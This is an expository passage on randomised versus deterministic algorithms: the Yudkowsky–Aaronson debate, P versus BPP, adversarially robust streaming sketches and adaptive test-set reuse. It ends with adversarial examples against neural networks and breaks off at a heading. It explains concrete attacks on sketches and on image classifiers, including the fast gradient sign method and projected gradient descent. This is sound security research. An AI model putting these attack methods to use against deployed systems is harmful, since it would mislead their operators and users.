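(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n · e^(−(sum of F)/2), so E[M] = sum of F ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n

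If there are 16 experts and the best one makes 10 mistakes, the deterministic algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes (2.41 × 14, rounded down), while the randomised algorithm makes at most about 19.4 on average (13.9 + 5.5).

Yudkowsky looks for the source of this apparent gain from noise. The random answers can't help the algorithm learn, because the feedback and the weights are the same in both versions. The difference comes from close votes. If 51% of the weight is wrong in every vote, the deterministic version always errs and the randomised version errs 51% of the time, so over ten rounds they make 10 mistakes and an average of 5.1. If 30% is wrong in every vote, the deterministic version never errs, while the randomised version still averages 3 mistakes in ten rounds. Randomising helps only if the inputs keep producing votes that are narrowly wrong.

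Yudkowsky then imagines giving the adversary a copy of the algorithm's random bits. The algorithm makes the same predictions, but the bound of 19.4 no longer holds. He concludes that the bound comes from restricting what the adversary may read rather than from better predictions. He also expects the deterministic version to win on most real problems if the experts do better than chance. One commenter simulated independent experts and found that the deterministic version did win, with both versions performing far better than their bounds. This supports Yudkowsky on inputs of that kind, but because the simulated errors were random and independent, it doesn't test the case the two sides disagree about, in which an adversary may choose the inputs.

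His remaining argument is right in general. Comparing two upper bounds proves little, because someone might find a better proof for the deterministic version. But here no proof can close the gap. Suppose the 16 experts split eight against eight, and the correct answer is whichever one the algorithm did not give. The eight experts who were right then split four against four, and the four who were right in that round split two against two, with the algorithm wrong each time. After three rounds the algorithm has made three mistakes, and two experts have made none. Those two then disagree for another 21 rounds, with the algorithm always wrong. They share 21 mistakes, so one of them has made at most 10, while the algorithm has made 24. This works against every deterministic algorithm, and anyone with its code can write out the whole sequence in advance. The randomised version averages at most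 19.4 mistakes on that sequence or any other with the same m and n.

### Maximum and expectation in six orders

Much of the argument was about which quantity to measure. Let T(r, z) be the cost when the random bits are r and the input is z. One can take a maximum or an average over each of them, in either order, which gives six measures, as a commenter in *Can noise have power?* pointed out. For quicksort with random pivots on a thousand distinct items, with all orders equally likely wherever the input is random, they come to:

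| Measure | What it assumes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| E over z, E over r | The input and the bits are both random | 10,986 |
| max over z of E over r | An adversary picks the input without seeing the bits | 10,986 |
| E over r of max over z | An adversary sees the bits, then picks the input | 499,500 |
| max over r of E over z | The bits are the worst possible, but the input is random | 10,986 |
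| E over z of max over r | The input is random, and the bits are the worst possible for it | 499,500 |
| max over z, max over r | The input and the bits are both the worst possible | 499,500 |

Yudkowsky thinks a designer should normally care about the average over both inputs and random bits. Aaronson uses the maximum over inputs of the average over bits, which is the expected work against an oblivious adversary. The thought experiment with copied bits instead uses the average over bits of the maximum over inputs. The commenter who wanted to count the random program's bad luck was using the maximum over both.

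A deterministic algorithm has no r, so its worst case is the same under every measure that takes a maximum over inputs. The critics found the comparison unfair because, in Aaronson's measure, the adversary can completely predict the deterministic program but not the randomised one. But that difference exists in practice, since someone who attacks a server can download its source code but normally can't download its seed.

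Another participant in *Can noise have power?* noted that "worst-case running time" usually means the double maximum, while Aaronson's measure is properly called "worst-case expected running time", which people often shorten to "expected running time". In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he did not want to redefine the term and only thought it misled readers.

### Steinhardt's replies

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, sided with Aaronson in 2014. He agreed that an agent with a probability distribution over everything relevant never needs to randomise, but he argued that designers often shouldn't work from such a distribution. One of his reasons comes from software engineering. Programmers build large systems from modules, each with a stated contract about its inputs and outputs. If the contract requires a list of numbers, the module can check each input. If it requires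 5% of the inputs to be of one kind and 7% of another, the module can't check this from any single input. Also, if module A calls B and B calls C, a condition on the distribution of C's inputs becomes a condition on B's, and then on A's.

One reader objected that nearly all software already restricts its inputs. Steinhardt replied that restricting which inputs are allowed is different from restricting how often each one occurs. If a module restricts how often inputs occur, calling it in one part of a program changes how other parts may call it. This seems to me the most useful of his arguments, because it gives library authors a reason to want a guarantee for every input even if no user is an adversary. It doesn't by itself favour randomness, though, since merge sort makes no random choices and its guarantee also holds for every input.

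Steinhardt also argued that Yudkowsky's talk of superintelligence makes the exception sound rarer than it is. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps losing to a slightly better opponent can stop losing on average by randomising. One reply was that this opponent is adversarial and smarter at this game, so the case falls under Yudkowsky's exception. The reply is logically sound, but it implies that the exception covers ordinary competitors as well as telepaths.

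Random choices can also help when there is no opponent. A commenter on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* describes two identical copies of a player who both win only if they choose different options. Any deterministic rule makes them choose the same option, so they always lose, but if each tosses a coin, they win half the time. Older Ethernet networks had this problem when two devices transmitted at once, so each device waited a random time before trying again.

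Another commenter on the same essay considers a program that estimates what share of the statements f(1), f(2), …, f(N) are true, where f is some mathematical property. Random sampling has the same guarantee for every f, but a fixed pattern of test points can give a badly wrong estimate because mathematics is full of regularities. For example, if the program checks every thousandth number and f(k) is "k is even", it estimates that all the statements are true when only half are. The commenter concludes that the term "adversarial telepath" loses its meaning if it covers mathematics.

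Yudkowsky's best reply concerns pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic programs that expand a short seed into a long string of random-looking bits. Nearly all "randomised" software uses them. He asked whether anyone could name a case, with no intelligent adversary, in which an algorithm worked with truly random bits but failed with a decent pseudorandom generator. He excluded the crude early generators that people usually cite. If no such case exists, then outside security, random bits are useful because they lack any pattern that matches the problem, and a deterministic program can produce bits with the same property.

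Aaronson had already granted much of this in 2008. He mentioned strange results from pseudorandom generators in simulations and hashing, but he shared the intuition that it should be possible to design generators good enough for any use likely to arise in practice. He added that nobody had proved this, and that trying to prove it leads to one of the main open problems in complexity theory.

### P versus BPP

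BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time, with at least a 2/3 probability of answering correctly on any given input. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary, because running the program repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes. Every problem in P is also in BPP, but it is not known whether the two classes are equal. If they are, randomness never saves more than a polynomial factor of running time on these problems.

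In Aaronson's problems about strings of bits, a program can only look at bits one at a time, and random choices reduce the number of looks from about 2n/3 to a constant. But a program without random choices can read the whole string in n steps, which is already polynomial, so these problems don't settle whether randomness is ever needed to solve a problem in polynomial time.

According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), Gill, who first defined BPP, conjectured that it was larger than P, and evidence for this accumulated for a time. Opinion changed when theorists found a way to convert hard problems into pseudorandom bits. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that P = BPP if some problem solvable in 2^(O(n)) time needs circuits of exponential size. Most researchers find that condition much easier to believe than P ≠ BPP, so they now believe,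 "through clenched teeth", that P = BPP.

The conversion works by making the seed very short. *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026) states that, under a similar assumption, a generator can expand a seed of d′ · log n bits, where d′ is a constant that depends on d, into n bits that no circuit of size nᵈ can distinguish from random ones with an advantage of 1/n or more. A BPP algorithm can then use the generator's output in place of random bits. On any input, a truly random string gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3, so at least 2/3 − 1/n of the seeds must also give it. Otherwise, the algorithm would distinguish the generator's output from random bits. There are only n^(d′) seeds, so a deterministic program can try them all and take the majority answer, which is certain to be right once n is greater than 6.

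This would show that Yudkowsky's principle holds for yes-or-no problems, but if d′ = 2 and n = 1,000, the deterministic program runs the randomised one a million times. That slowdown is polynomial, but it makes the program impractical as a replacement for a single run with a secret seed.

Steinhardt argues that if randomness were useless for the simple reasons Yudkowsky gives, P = BPP should be easy to prove, but nobody has proved it after decades of work. The averaging argument doesn't help, because it only shows that some setting of the random bits works well for one distribution of inputs, and P requires a program that is right on every input. A universal distribution over inputs doesn't help either, since an algorithm with a low enough error probability under it must be right on every input. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled P versus BPP. His principle is about what a designer with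 enough knowledge could do, and it leaves open how long it would take to find the deterministic algorithm.

A proof may be far off. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that removing randomness in general would imply some lower bounds on circuit size, which theorists have found very hard to prove. It is also unknown whether removing randomness requires bounds as strong as those Impagliazzo and Wigderson assumed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not disprove their condition. It rules out 3-SAT as the hard problem, but the condition requires only that some problem solvable in 2^(O(n)) time be hard.

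### Deterministic replacements in 2025 and 2026

For particular problems, researchers keep finding the deterministic methods that Jaynes predicted. One such problem is bipartite matching, which means pairing off two groups of n people so that everyone gets a willing partner. Since the 1980s, theorists had known how to do this very fast on many parallel processors, but only with random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a proof by Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf that a deterministic program can also do it in time polynomial in log n, with polynomially many processors.

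In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did the same for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network. A randomised algorithm already found these trees in linear time, but the best deterministic one was slightly slower. Aaronson calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades. Khanna and colleagues write that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Jaynes was right about these problems, but the "more thought" took decades, which is a good reason to use a randomised algorithm until an equally good deterministic one is found.

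The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, has turned Yudkowsky's principle into a research programme. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, cites the principle and conjectures that something similar holds for neural networks. Researchers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. ARC believes that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that a program could use to estimate the average without sampling, at least as accurately and in about the same time.

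Suppose that a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough estimate based on its structure is 50%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. If we know that only the first ten bits affect the output, a program can instead check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and find the exact percentage.

By late 2025 ARC had such a method for the share of space on the chosen side of several randomly placed planes. It also had a proof sketch for networks with random weights and partial results for a network with one trained layer. ARC has since reported fairly general methods for averages of products of random functions. Part of the problem is drawn at random, and the conjecture requires only a low average error over those draws. The explanation can't depend on the draws, so requiring accuracy on every one would mean the estimator had to predict arbitrary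 programs without help.

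## Inputs chosen after seeing the algorithm's outputs

Random pivots and random hash functions protect a program from any input that someone chooses before the program draws its random bits. But many programs publish answers while data is still arriving, and the people who read those answers often supply some of the later data. Their inputs then depend on the answers and, through them, on the random bits.

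The usual guarantee for a randomised algorithm has the form

for every input z, P(the answer for z is wrong) ≤ δ

where the probability is over the random bits. With δ = 1%, each input has its own 1% of unlucky bit strings, and it is quite possible for every bit string to be unlucky for some input. An adversary who has learned something about the bits can look for that input, much as McIlroy's comparison function steered a sort while it was running.

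### A game played in rounds

Most of the theory concerns streaming algorithms, which receive a series of updates such as "add 3 to item 17". The running totals form a vector with one coordinate for each of n possible items. The algorithm must keep a current estimate of some property of this vector, such as the number of distinct items, using far less memory than storing the vector would take.

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem as a game. In each round, the adversary picks an update, the algorithm processes it and outputs an estimate, and the adversary sees the estimate before picking the next update. The adversary has unlimited computing power and wins if any estimate is off by more than a factor of 1 ± ε. A deterministic algorithm that is right on every stream can't lose, but for counting distinct items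 and many similar problems it needs memory proportional to n.

Inputs can depend on an algorithm's earlier outputs even when no one is attacking it. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues describe a database user who sees the state of the data after each update and decides what to enter next. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2018) mentions a grocery store that restocks according to its estimated best sellers, which changes what it sells. Proofs that assume the inputs are independent of the outputs no longer apply in ordinary uses like these. The examples don't show how large the errors become, and harmless feedback may never produce inputs close to those an attacker would choose.

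An attacker who can see which items are sampled can make even a fair random sample unrepresentative. Suppose a program estimates the median of a stream of numbers between 0 and 1 by keeping each number with probability 1%. The attacker first sends 0.5. If the program keeps it, the attacker sends only larger numbers from then on, and otherwise only smaller ones. The attacker repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Every kept number is then smaller than everything after it, and every discarded number is larger than everything after it, so the sample consists of the smallest numbers in the stream. After 10,000 numbers, the median of the sample is roughly the 50th smallest number in the stream instead of the 5,000th.

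Each number this attack sends needs about one more binary digit than the last, so a real computer would soon run out of digits. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cite an earlier result that a somewhat larger sample is fairly robust to adaptive inputs.

### One counter and a hundred signs

The sum of the squares of a vector's coordinates is its squared length. Databases use it to predict how large a table will become when they join it to itself. In the 1990s Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy found a way to estimate it with a single counter. The program gives each coordinate i a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and maintains

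c = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

When xᵢ changes by some amount, the program adds that amount times sᵢ to the counter. Its estimate is c², which is correct on average:

E[c²] = (sum of xᵢ²) + (sum over i ≠ j of xᵢxⱼ · E[sᵢsⱼ]) = sum of xᵢ²

The second sum vanishes because two independent signs are as likely to differ as to agree. Small summaries like this one are called sketches.

Now suppose an attacker enters one copy each of items 1 and 2, so the squared length is 2. The counter holds s₁ + s₂, and the estimate is 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ. The estimate is correct on average, but either answer reveals whether the signs agree. The attacker then replaces item 2 with item 3, and so on. With 100 coordinates, 99 such queries reveal whether each of the other signs agrees with the first.

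The attacker then submits a vector with 1 in each coordinate whose sign agrees with s₁ and −1 in each of the others. All 100 terms have the same sign, so c is 100 or −100, and the estimate is 10,000 for a vector whose squared length is 100. The attacker never learns whether s₁ is +1 or −1, but this doesn't matter because the counter is squared.

Practical sketches average the squares of many counters, each with its own signs, so a query about one pair reveals much less. They take more queries to break, but they do break, even if the attacker can only add items. Woodruff and Zhou present an attack of this kind by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues on a sketch with t counters. The attacker enters many copies of item 1, then adds one copy of each new item in turn. A new item on its own would raise the estimate by exactly 1. If the estimate rises by less, the item's signs mostly oppose what the counters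 already hold, and the attacker adds a second copy to push the counters further towards zero. (If it rises by exactly 1, the attacker tosses a coin.)

With 1,000 counters and 316 copies of item 1, the squared length starts at about 100,000. Each new item raises the squared length by 2.5 on average, but at first lowers the estimate by about 5.5. After roughly 8,600 new items, the estimate is half the true value. Ten times as many counters would make the sketch more accurate on a fixed stream, but the attacker would need only about ten times as many items to make the estimate this wrong.

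### No linear sketch is safe

The sign-vector sketch is a linear sketch, which stores the product Ax for some matrix A with r rows and n columns. Linear sketches are popular because they handle additions and deletions equally well. In 2013, Hardt and Woodruff presented a proof that linear sketches cannot safely estimate length while saving much space. For any factor B of at least 2, and any linear sketch with up to n − O(log(nB)) rows, an attacker can use a number of queries polynomial in r and B to find inputs on which the sketch often fails to tell vectors of length at most 1 from vectors of length at least B. A sketch with more rows than this saves almost no space compared with storing the whole vector.

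A linear sketch is vulnerable because its matrix has fewer rows than columns and so maps some nonzero vectors to zero. For example, suppose a sketch of three coordinates stores only x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. The vector (1000, −1000, 1000) leaves both counters at 0, as does an empty stream, so the two cannot be distinguished from the counters.

To find such vectors, the attacker has to learn the directions that the rows of A span. Hardt and Woodruff's attacker sends random vectors and notes which ones the sketch classifies as long. These tend to have a slightly larger component than usual in the span of the rows, since the sketch stores only that component. One such vector gives very little information, so the attacker collects many and computes the direction they have most in common (the top singular vector of the matrix they form), which lies almost entirely in the span of the rows. The attacker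 then avoids this direction in later queries, which makes about one row of the sketch useless, and repeats the process. After at most r rounds, too little of the sketch is left to estimate a vector's length.

The theorem holds even with unlimited computing time for turning Ax into an answer. The attack runs in polynomial time, so cryptography that is secure only against polynomial-time attackers can't protect a linear sketch.

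This theorem did not apply directly to real streams, because its attack uses real numbers of unlimited precision and stream updates are whole numbers. Rounding the queries would break the symmetry that the proof needs. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) solved this by drawing queries from a whole-number version of the normal distribution. Once a little noise is added, an integer sketch gives almost the same results for these queries as for normally distributed real ones. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ0 Estimation for Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had already broken linear sketches that count distinct items. Its attack finds the coordinates that the sketch keeps the most information about and sets them to zero in all later queries. The attack takes about r⁸ queries for a sketch with r rows, or 10¹⁶ for 100 rows, so it is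 more a proof that these sketches have no general guarantee than a practical threat.

### Revealing less about the random bits

Robustness takes fairly little extra memory if items are only added. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues base their remedies on the flip number λ, the largest number of times the true value can change by a factor of 1 ± ε during a stream. A count that only grows goes through fewer than 150 increases of 10% on its way to a million, however many updates there are. An algorithm allowed an error of 10% therefore doesn't need to change its output after every update.

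In sketch switching, the program runs many independent sketches but publishes the estimate of only one. It repeats the published number until the active sketch's estimate has moved too far from it, then publishes the new estimate, retires that sketch and switches to an unused one. While the published number stays the same, the adversary learns nothing about the active sketch except that it hasn't yet triggered a change. A deterministic adversary would send one fixed series of updates during that time, so the ordinary guarantee for fixed streams applies. This also covers a randomised adversary, which is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones. Each change uses up one sketch. The proof uses changes of ε/8 to leave room for the sketches' own errors, which raises the limit from 150 to about 1,100 sketches when ε = 10%.

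The other remedy, bounding computation paths, uses a single sketch with a tiny failure probability δ. The published number changes at most λ times, which limits how many sequences of outputs a deterministic adversary could see, and each sequence leads to one fixed stream. If the sketch is unlikely to fail on any of those streams, the adversary is unlikely to make it fail. The number of streams is enormous, since there are more than 2²¹⁰⁰ ways to choose the times of 150 changes among a million updates. But a sketch's memory typically grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so it increases only by a factor in the thousands.

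A later method borrows from differential privacy, which was designed to protect people's records in published statistics. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ρ · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

where ρ and δ are small. Here the "records" are the random bits of many copies of a sketch, and M publishes a noisy median of their estimates. Replacing the bits of one copy barely affects what the adversary sees, so the adversary can't tailor the stream to most of the copies. Woodruff and Zhou show that the number of copies needed grows with √λ instead of λ, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 changes, that means a multiple of 100 copies instead of 10,000.

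The best methods for streams without deletions avoid most of the remaining overhead by estimating only the growth since an earlier, accurate estimate. If the value has grown by 2%, estimating that growth to within 50% keeps the overall error to about 1%, and a much smaller sketch can do this. The memory then grows as 1/ε², as it does for ordinary sketches, compared with 1/ε^2.5 for the privacy method and 1/ε³ for sketch switching. For an error of 1%, these terms are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000.

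Cryptography can also protect an algorithm if the adversary's computing time is limited. For counting distinct items, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues scramble each item with a secret-key function such as AES before passing it to an ordinary algorithm. This takes essentially no more memory than the best algorithm for fixed streams, but the key must stay secret. The known guarantees against a white-box adversary are much weaker. For a vector with a million coordinates, an algorithm by Woodruff and Zhou uses memory on the order of 1,000 numbers but may be wrong by a factor of 1,000. It relies on a lattice problem that is thought to be hard.

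Even without deletions, making an algorithm robust can greatly worsen its output. Suppose a program must colour the points of a growing network so that no two linked points share a colour. An adversary can look at the current colouring and link points with the same colour. If each point has at most Δ links and memory is roughly proportional to the number of points, Δ + 1 colours are enough for a fixed stream, but a robust algorithm needs about Δ² (ignoring logarithmic factors). For Δ = 1,000, that is on the order of a million colours instead of 1,001.

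### Streams with deletions

The flip-number methods become inefficient when the stream allows deletions. An adversary can repeatedly add and delete one item in an otherwise empty stream, so that the squared length switches between 1 and 0 at every update. For a stream of m updates, the privacy method then needs memory of about √m. In November 2025, *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) still gave about m^0.4 as the best known memory bound for squared length, or 10,000 for ten billion updates. Ordinary sketches, by comparison, need only a power of log m.

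*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) reduced the robust figure to a polynomial in log n and 1/ε, for streams whose length is polynomial in n. This doesn't contradict Hardt and Woodruff, because the algorithm is not a linear sketch. A linear sketch draws all its random bits at the start, so an attacker has the whole stream to uncover them. The new algorithm starts new sketches throughout the stream.

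The difficulty is that a fresh sketch contains nothing about earlier updates. Let z be the vector when the fresh sketch starts and q the sum of the updates since then. The squared length of the current vector is

‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖q‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩

where ⟨z, q⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The old sketch gives the first term and the fresh one gives the second, but neither gives the third. If q has little to do with z, the third term is small and the program can ignore it. If the adversary deletes everything, however, then q = −z, and adding the first two terms gives 2‖z‖² when the true answer is 0.

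But to make the third term large, an adversary has to send updates that resemble z or −z, and the program can use these to improve a guess z′ of z. The guess starts at zero, and the program estimates the squared length as ‖z − z′‖² + ‖z′ + q‖². It checks this estimate against the old sketch. Whenever the check fails, the program moves z′ along the line of z′ + q, which reduces ‖z − z′‖² to at most 1 − ε² times its previous value. For ε = 10% and a squared length of up to 10¹², the check can fail only about 2,750 times. The old sketch therefore reveals only a limited amount about its random bits, and the computation-path argument applies to it. The fresh sketches need protection too, so the program applies the same method to them on shorter and shorter stretches of the stream.

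*Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) extended such guarantees to other measures, including the number of distinct items, with estimates accurate to within any chosen factor 1 + ε. These bounds can hide large powers of log n and 1/ε, so they don't yet show that the algorithms are practical. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) examines whether robustness for squared length requires extra memory when deletions are allowed, and connects this question with a problem from statistics.

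### Reusing one test set

A similar problem arises in statistics when a developer repeatedly scores a model on the same test set and adjusts it after each score. Each new model depends on the earlier scores, which depend on which examples happened to be in the test set. The random sample corresponds to a randomized algorithm's random bits. Adaptive data analysis studies how far such scores can differ from the accuracy on new data.

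If a test set has 1,000 examples labeled "yes" or "no" by coin toss, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. If a developer fixes 1,000 classifiers in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives at least a 95% chance that all of them score within 7.3 percentage points of 50%.

Suppose instead that the developer submits 1,000 classifiers that answer at random. Their scores differ from 50% by about 1.3 points on average. The developer reverses every answer of each classifier that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each classifier is now right on about 51.3% of the test examples, and the majority vote is right on about 79%, although it is right only half the time on new examples. With 100 submissions, the majority vote would still score about 60%. Picking the best of the 1,000 random classifiers would give about 55%, so most of the false improvement comes from using the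 scores to build a new classifier.

Woodruff and Zhou describe this as a correlation attack and note that the number of queries it needs is proportional to n, the size of the test set. Adding noise to the scores can help, but they cite an attack that defeats any method of answering after about n² queries. Another option is to publish less. If a leaderboard reports a new best score only when it beats the old one by at least a percentage point, the reported score can change at most 50 times between 50% and 100%. The computation-path argument then applies, provided the test set is large enough.

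In practice, researchers seem to have done much less damage than the attack would allow. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two heavily used benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If the drop had come from overfitting, meaning that years of reuse had produced progress only on the old test set, later models' gains should have shrunk on the new images, but they were larger.

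*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants in these competitions see their scores on one test set while they work, and are ranked at the end by their scores on a second, unused set. But most entrants were trying to build better models, and someone who only wants a high score can still use the majority vote.

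## Adversarial examples in neural networks

An attacker who knows a model can adjust an input until the model gets it wrong. This is the reverse of reusing a test set, where someone can adjust a model until it fits known inputs. The attacker usually starts with an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph, and looks for a small change that makes the answer wrong.

### A maximum over allowed changes

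A classifier usually gives each label a probability, and its loss is large when the correct label gets a low one. For an input x with correct label y, the usual loss is

L(x, y) = −ln p(y | x)

which is about 0.1 if the correct label gets 90% and 4.6 if it gets 1%. The attacker may add any change δ from the perturbation set Δ, and the worst case at x is

max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)

Robust error counts only wrong labels, but the loss rises gradually as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. An attacker can therefore use the loss to tell that a change is helping before the predicted label flips and x + δ becomes an adversarial example.

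Most papers define Δ by a limit ε on the size of the change. The two common measures of size are

maximum change: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a maximum change of 0.01 and a Euclidean length of 1. Turning one black pixel white also gives a Euclidean length of 1, but the maximum change is 1. A limit of 0.01 on the maximum change therefore allows the faint change to the whole image but not the change to the single pixel.

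### From spam filters to photographs

Spammers were changing inputs to fool classifiers well before anyone did it to image networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each change. The filter, naive Bayes, adds up a score for each feature of a message, such as a word, and blocks the message if the total is too high. Suppose a message is 4 points over the limit. Disguising one word would remove 3 points for a penalty of 2, and adding either of two harmless words would remove 2.5 or 1.5 points for a penalty of 1 each. The spammer's best option is to add both harmless words, for a total penalty of 2, if getting through is worth more than that. With many features, finding the combination with the lowest penalty is NP-hard, but rounding the scores makes it possible to find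 a good approximation quickly. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates these changes, and in their experiments it could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

Both players in that game know each other's costs, and the spammer knows the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and showed how a spammer can learn enough about a linear filter to attack it.

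Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). They altered a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, limiting the total change in grey level to 5,000, or 2.5% of the possible total. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can add content to these files but can't safely remove it, and the detectors were still easy to evade.

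Biggio and colleagues' method sometimes produced inputs unlike any real data, on which the classifier's behaviour is unpredictable. They therefore added a "mimicry" term that favours inputs resembling known harmless ones. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, attacks on neural networks were not very successful without this term, but were highly successful with it and full knowledge of the network.

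Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the best-known discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. For leading image networks, the change could be too small for people to see. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data. Research on attacking classifiers was already well established, with a workshop on the subject as early as 2007, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field. But unlike these images, spam that gets past a filter usually looks altered to a person.

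### Ten thousand small changes

The simplest model with this weakness is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The image has 10,000 pixels, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.01. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and together they lower it by 10.

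If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of 10,000 independent effects of ±0.001 is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. These changes, and the white dot, compare as follows:

| Change to the image | Maximum change | Euclidean length | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01, in the worst direction | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| Every pixel by 0.01, in random directions | 0.01 | 1 | About 0.1 |
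| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a score of 5 gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. Random changes usually keep that probability between 99.2% and 99.4%. The worst change lowers the score to −5, which gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%.

The chance that randomly chosen directions are all the worst ones is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so testing with random noise will almost certainly never find this input. Testing first-item quicksort only on random orders is likely to miss sorted lists for the same reason. But an attacker who knows the weights can write down the worst change without searching.

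*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general formula for how far small pixel changes can move a linear classifier's score. With n pixels, an average weight size of m and a limit of ε per pixel, the worst change moves the score by εmn. If the weights are all about the same size, random changes move it by about εm√n, so the worst change has √n times the effect. On real images of 3s and 7s, an attack with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of that size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

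### Following the gradient

A neural network passes its input through many layers, so no single list of weights shows the worst change. But for very small changes, the network behaves almost like a linear model whose "weights" are the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL. This gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each pixel gets brighter. Training already computes such rates for the network's weights by working backwards through the layers, and the same method gives them for the pixels with little extra computation.

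Goodfellow and colleagues used this for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

It moves every pixel by the full amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, this is exactly the worst change. For a network it is only an estimate, but often good enough. In their most famous example, an image network was 57.7% sure that a photograph showed a panda. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, it was 99.3% sure that the photograph showed a gibbon. Their results on whole test sets were:

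| Model | Test images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | Small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout was then a leading network design. The photographs had been rescaled, so the values of ε for the two kinds of image are not directly comparable. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks fail because they are too close to linear, but others have since disputed this explanation.

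Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and P is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed one if a step has gone too far. For a limit on the maximum change, P clips each pixel. If a pixel starts at 0.500 and ε = 0.01, it must stay between 0.490 and 0.510, so P turns 0.513 into 0.510. For a limit on the Euclidean length, P shrinks every pixel's change by the same factor. Biggio and colleagues' algorithm already worked this way, stepping along the gradient and projecting whenever the input strayed too far from the original.

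Such a search can get stuck at a change that is bad but not the worst. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A successful attack proves that a model fails on an input, but an attack can also miss a change that would make the model fail. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack may lower the estimate.

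### Attacking a model with hidden weights

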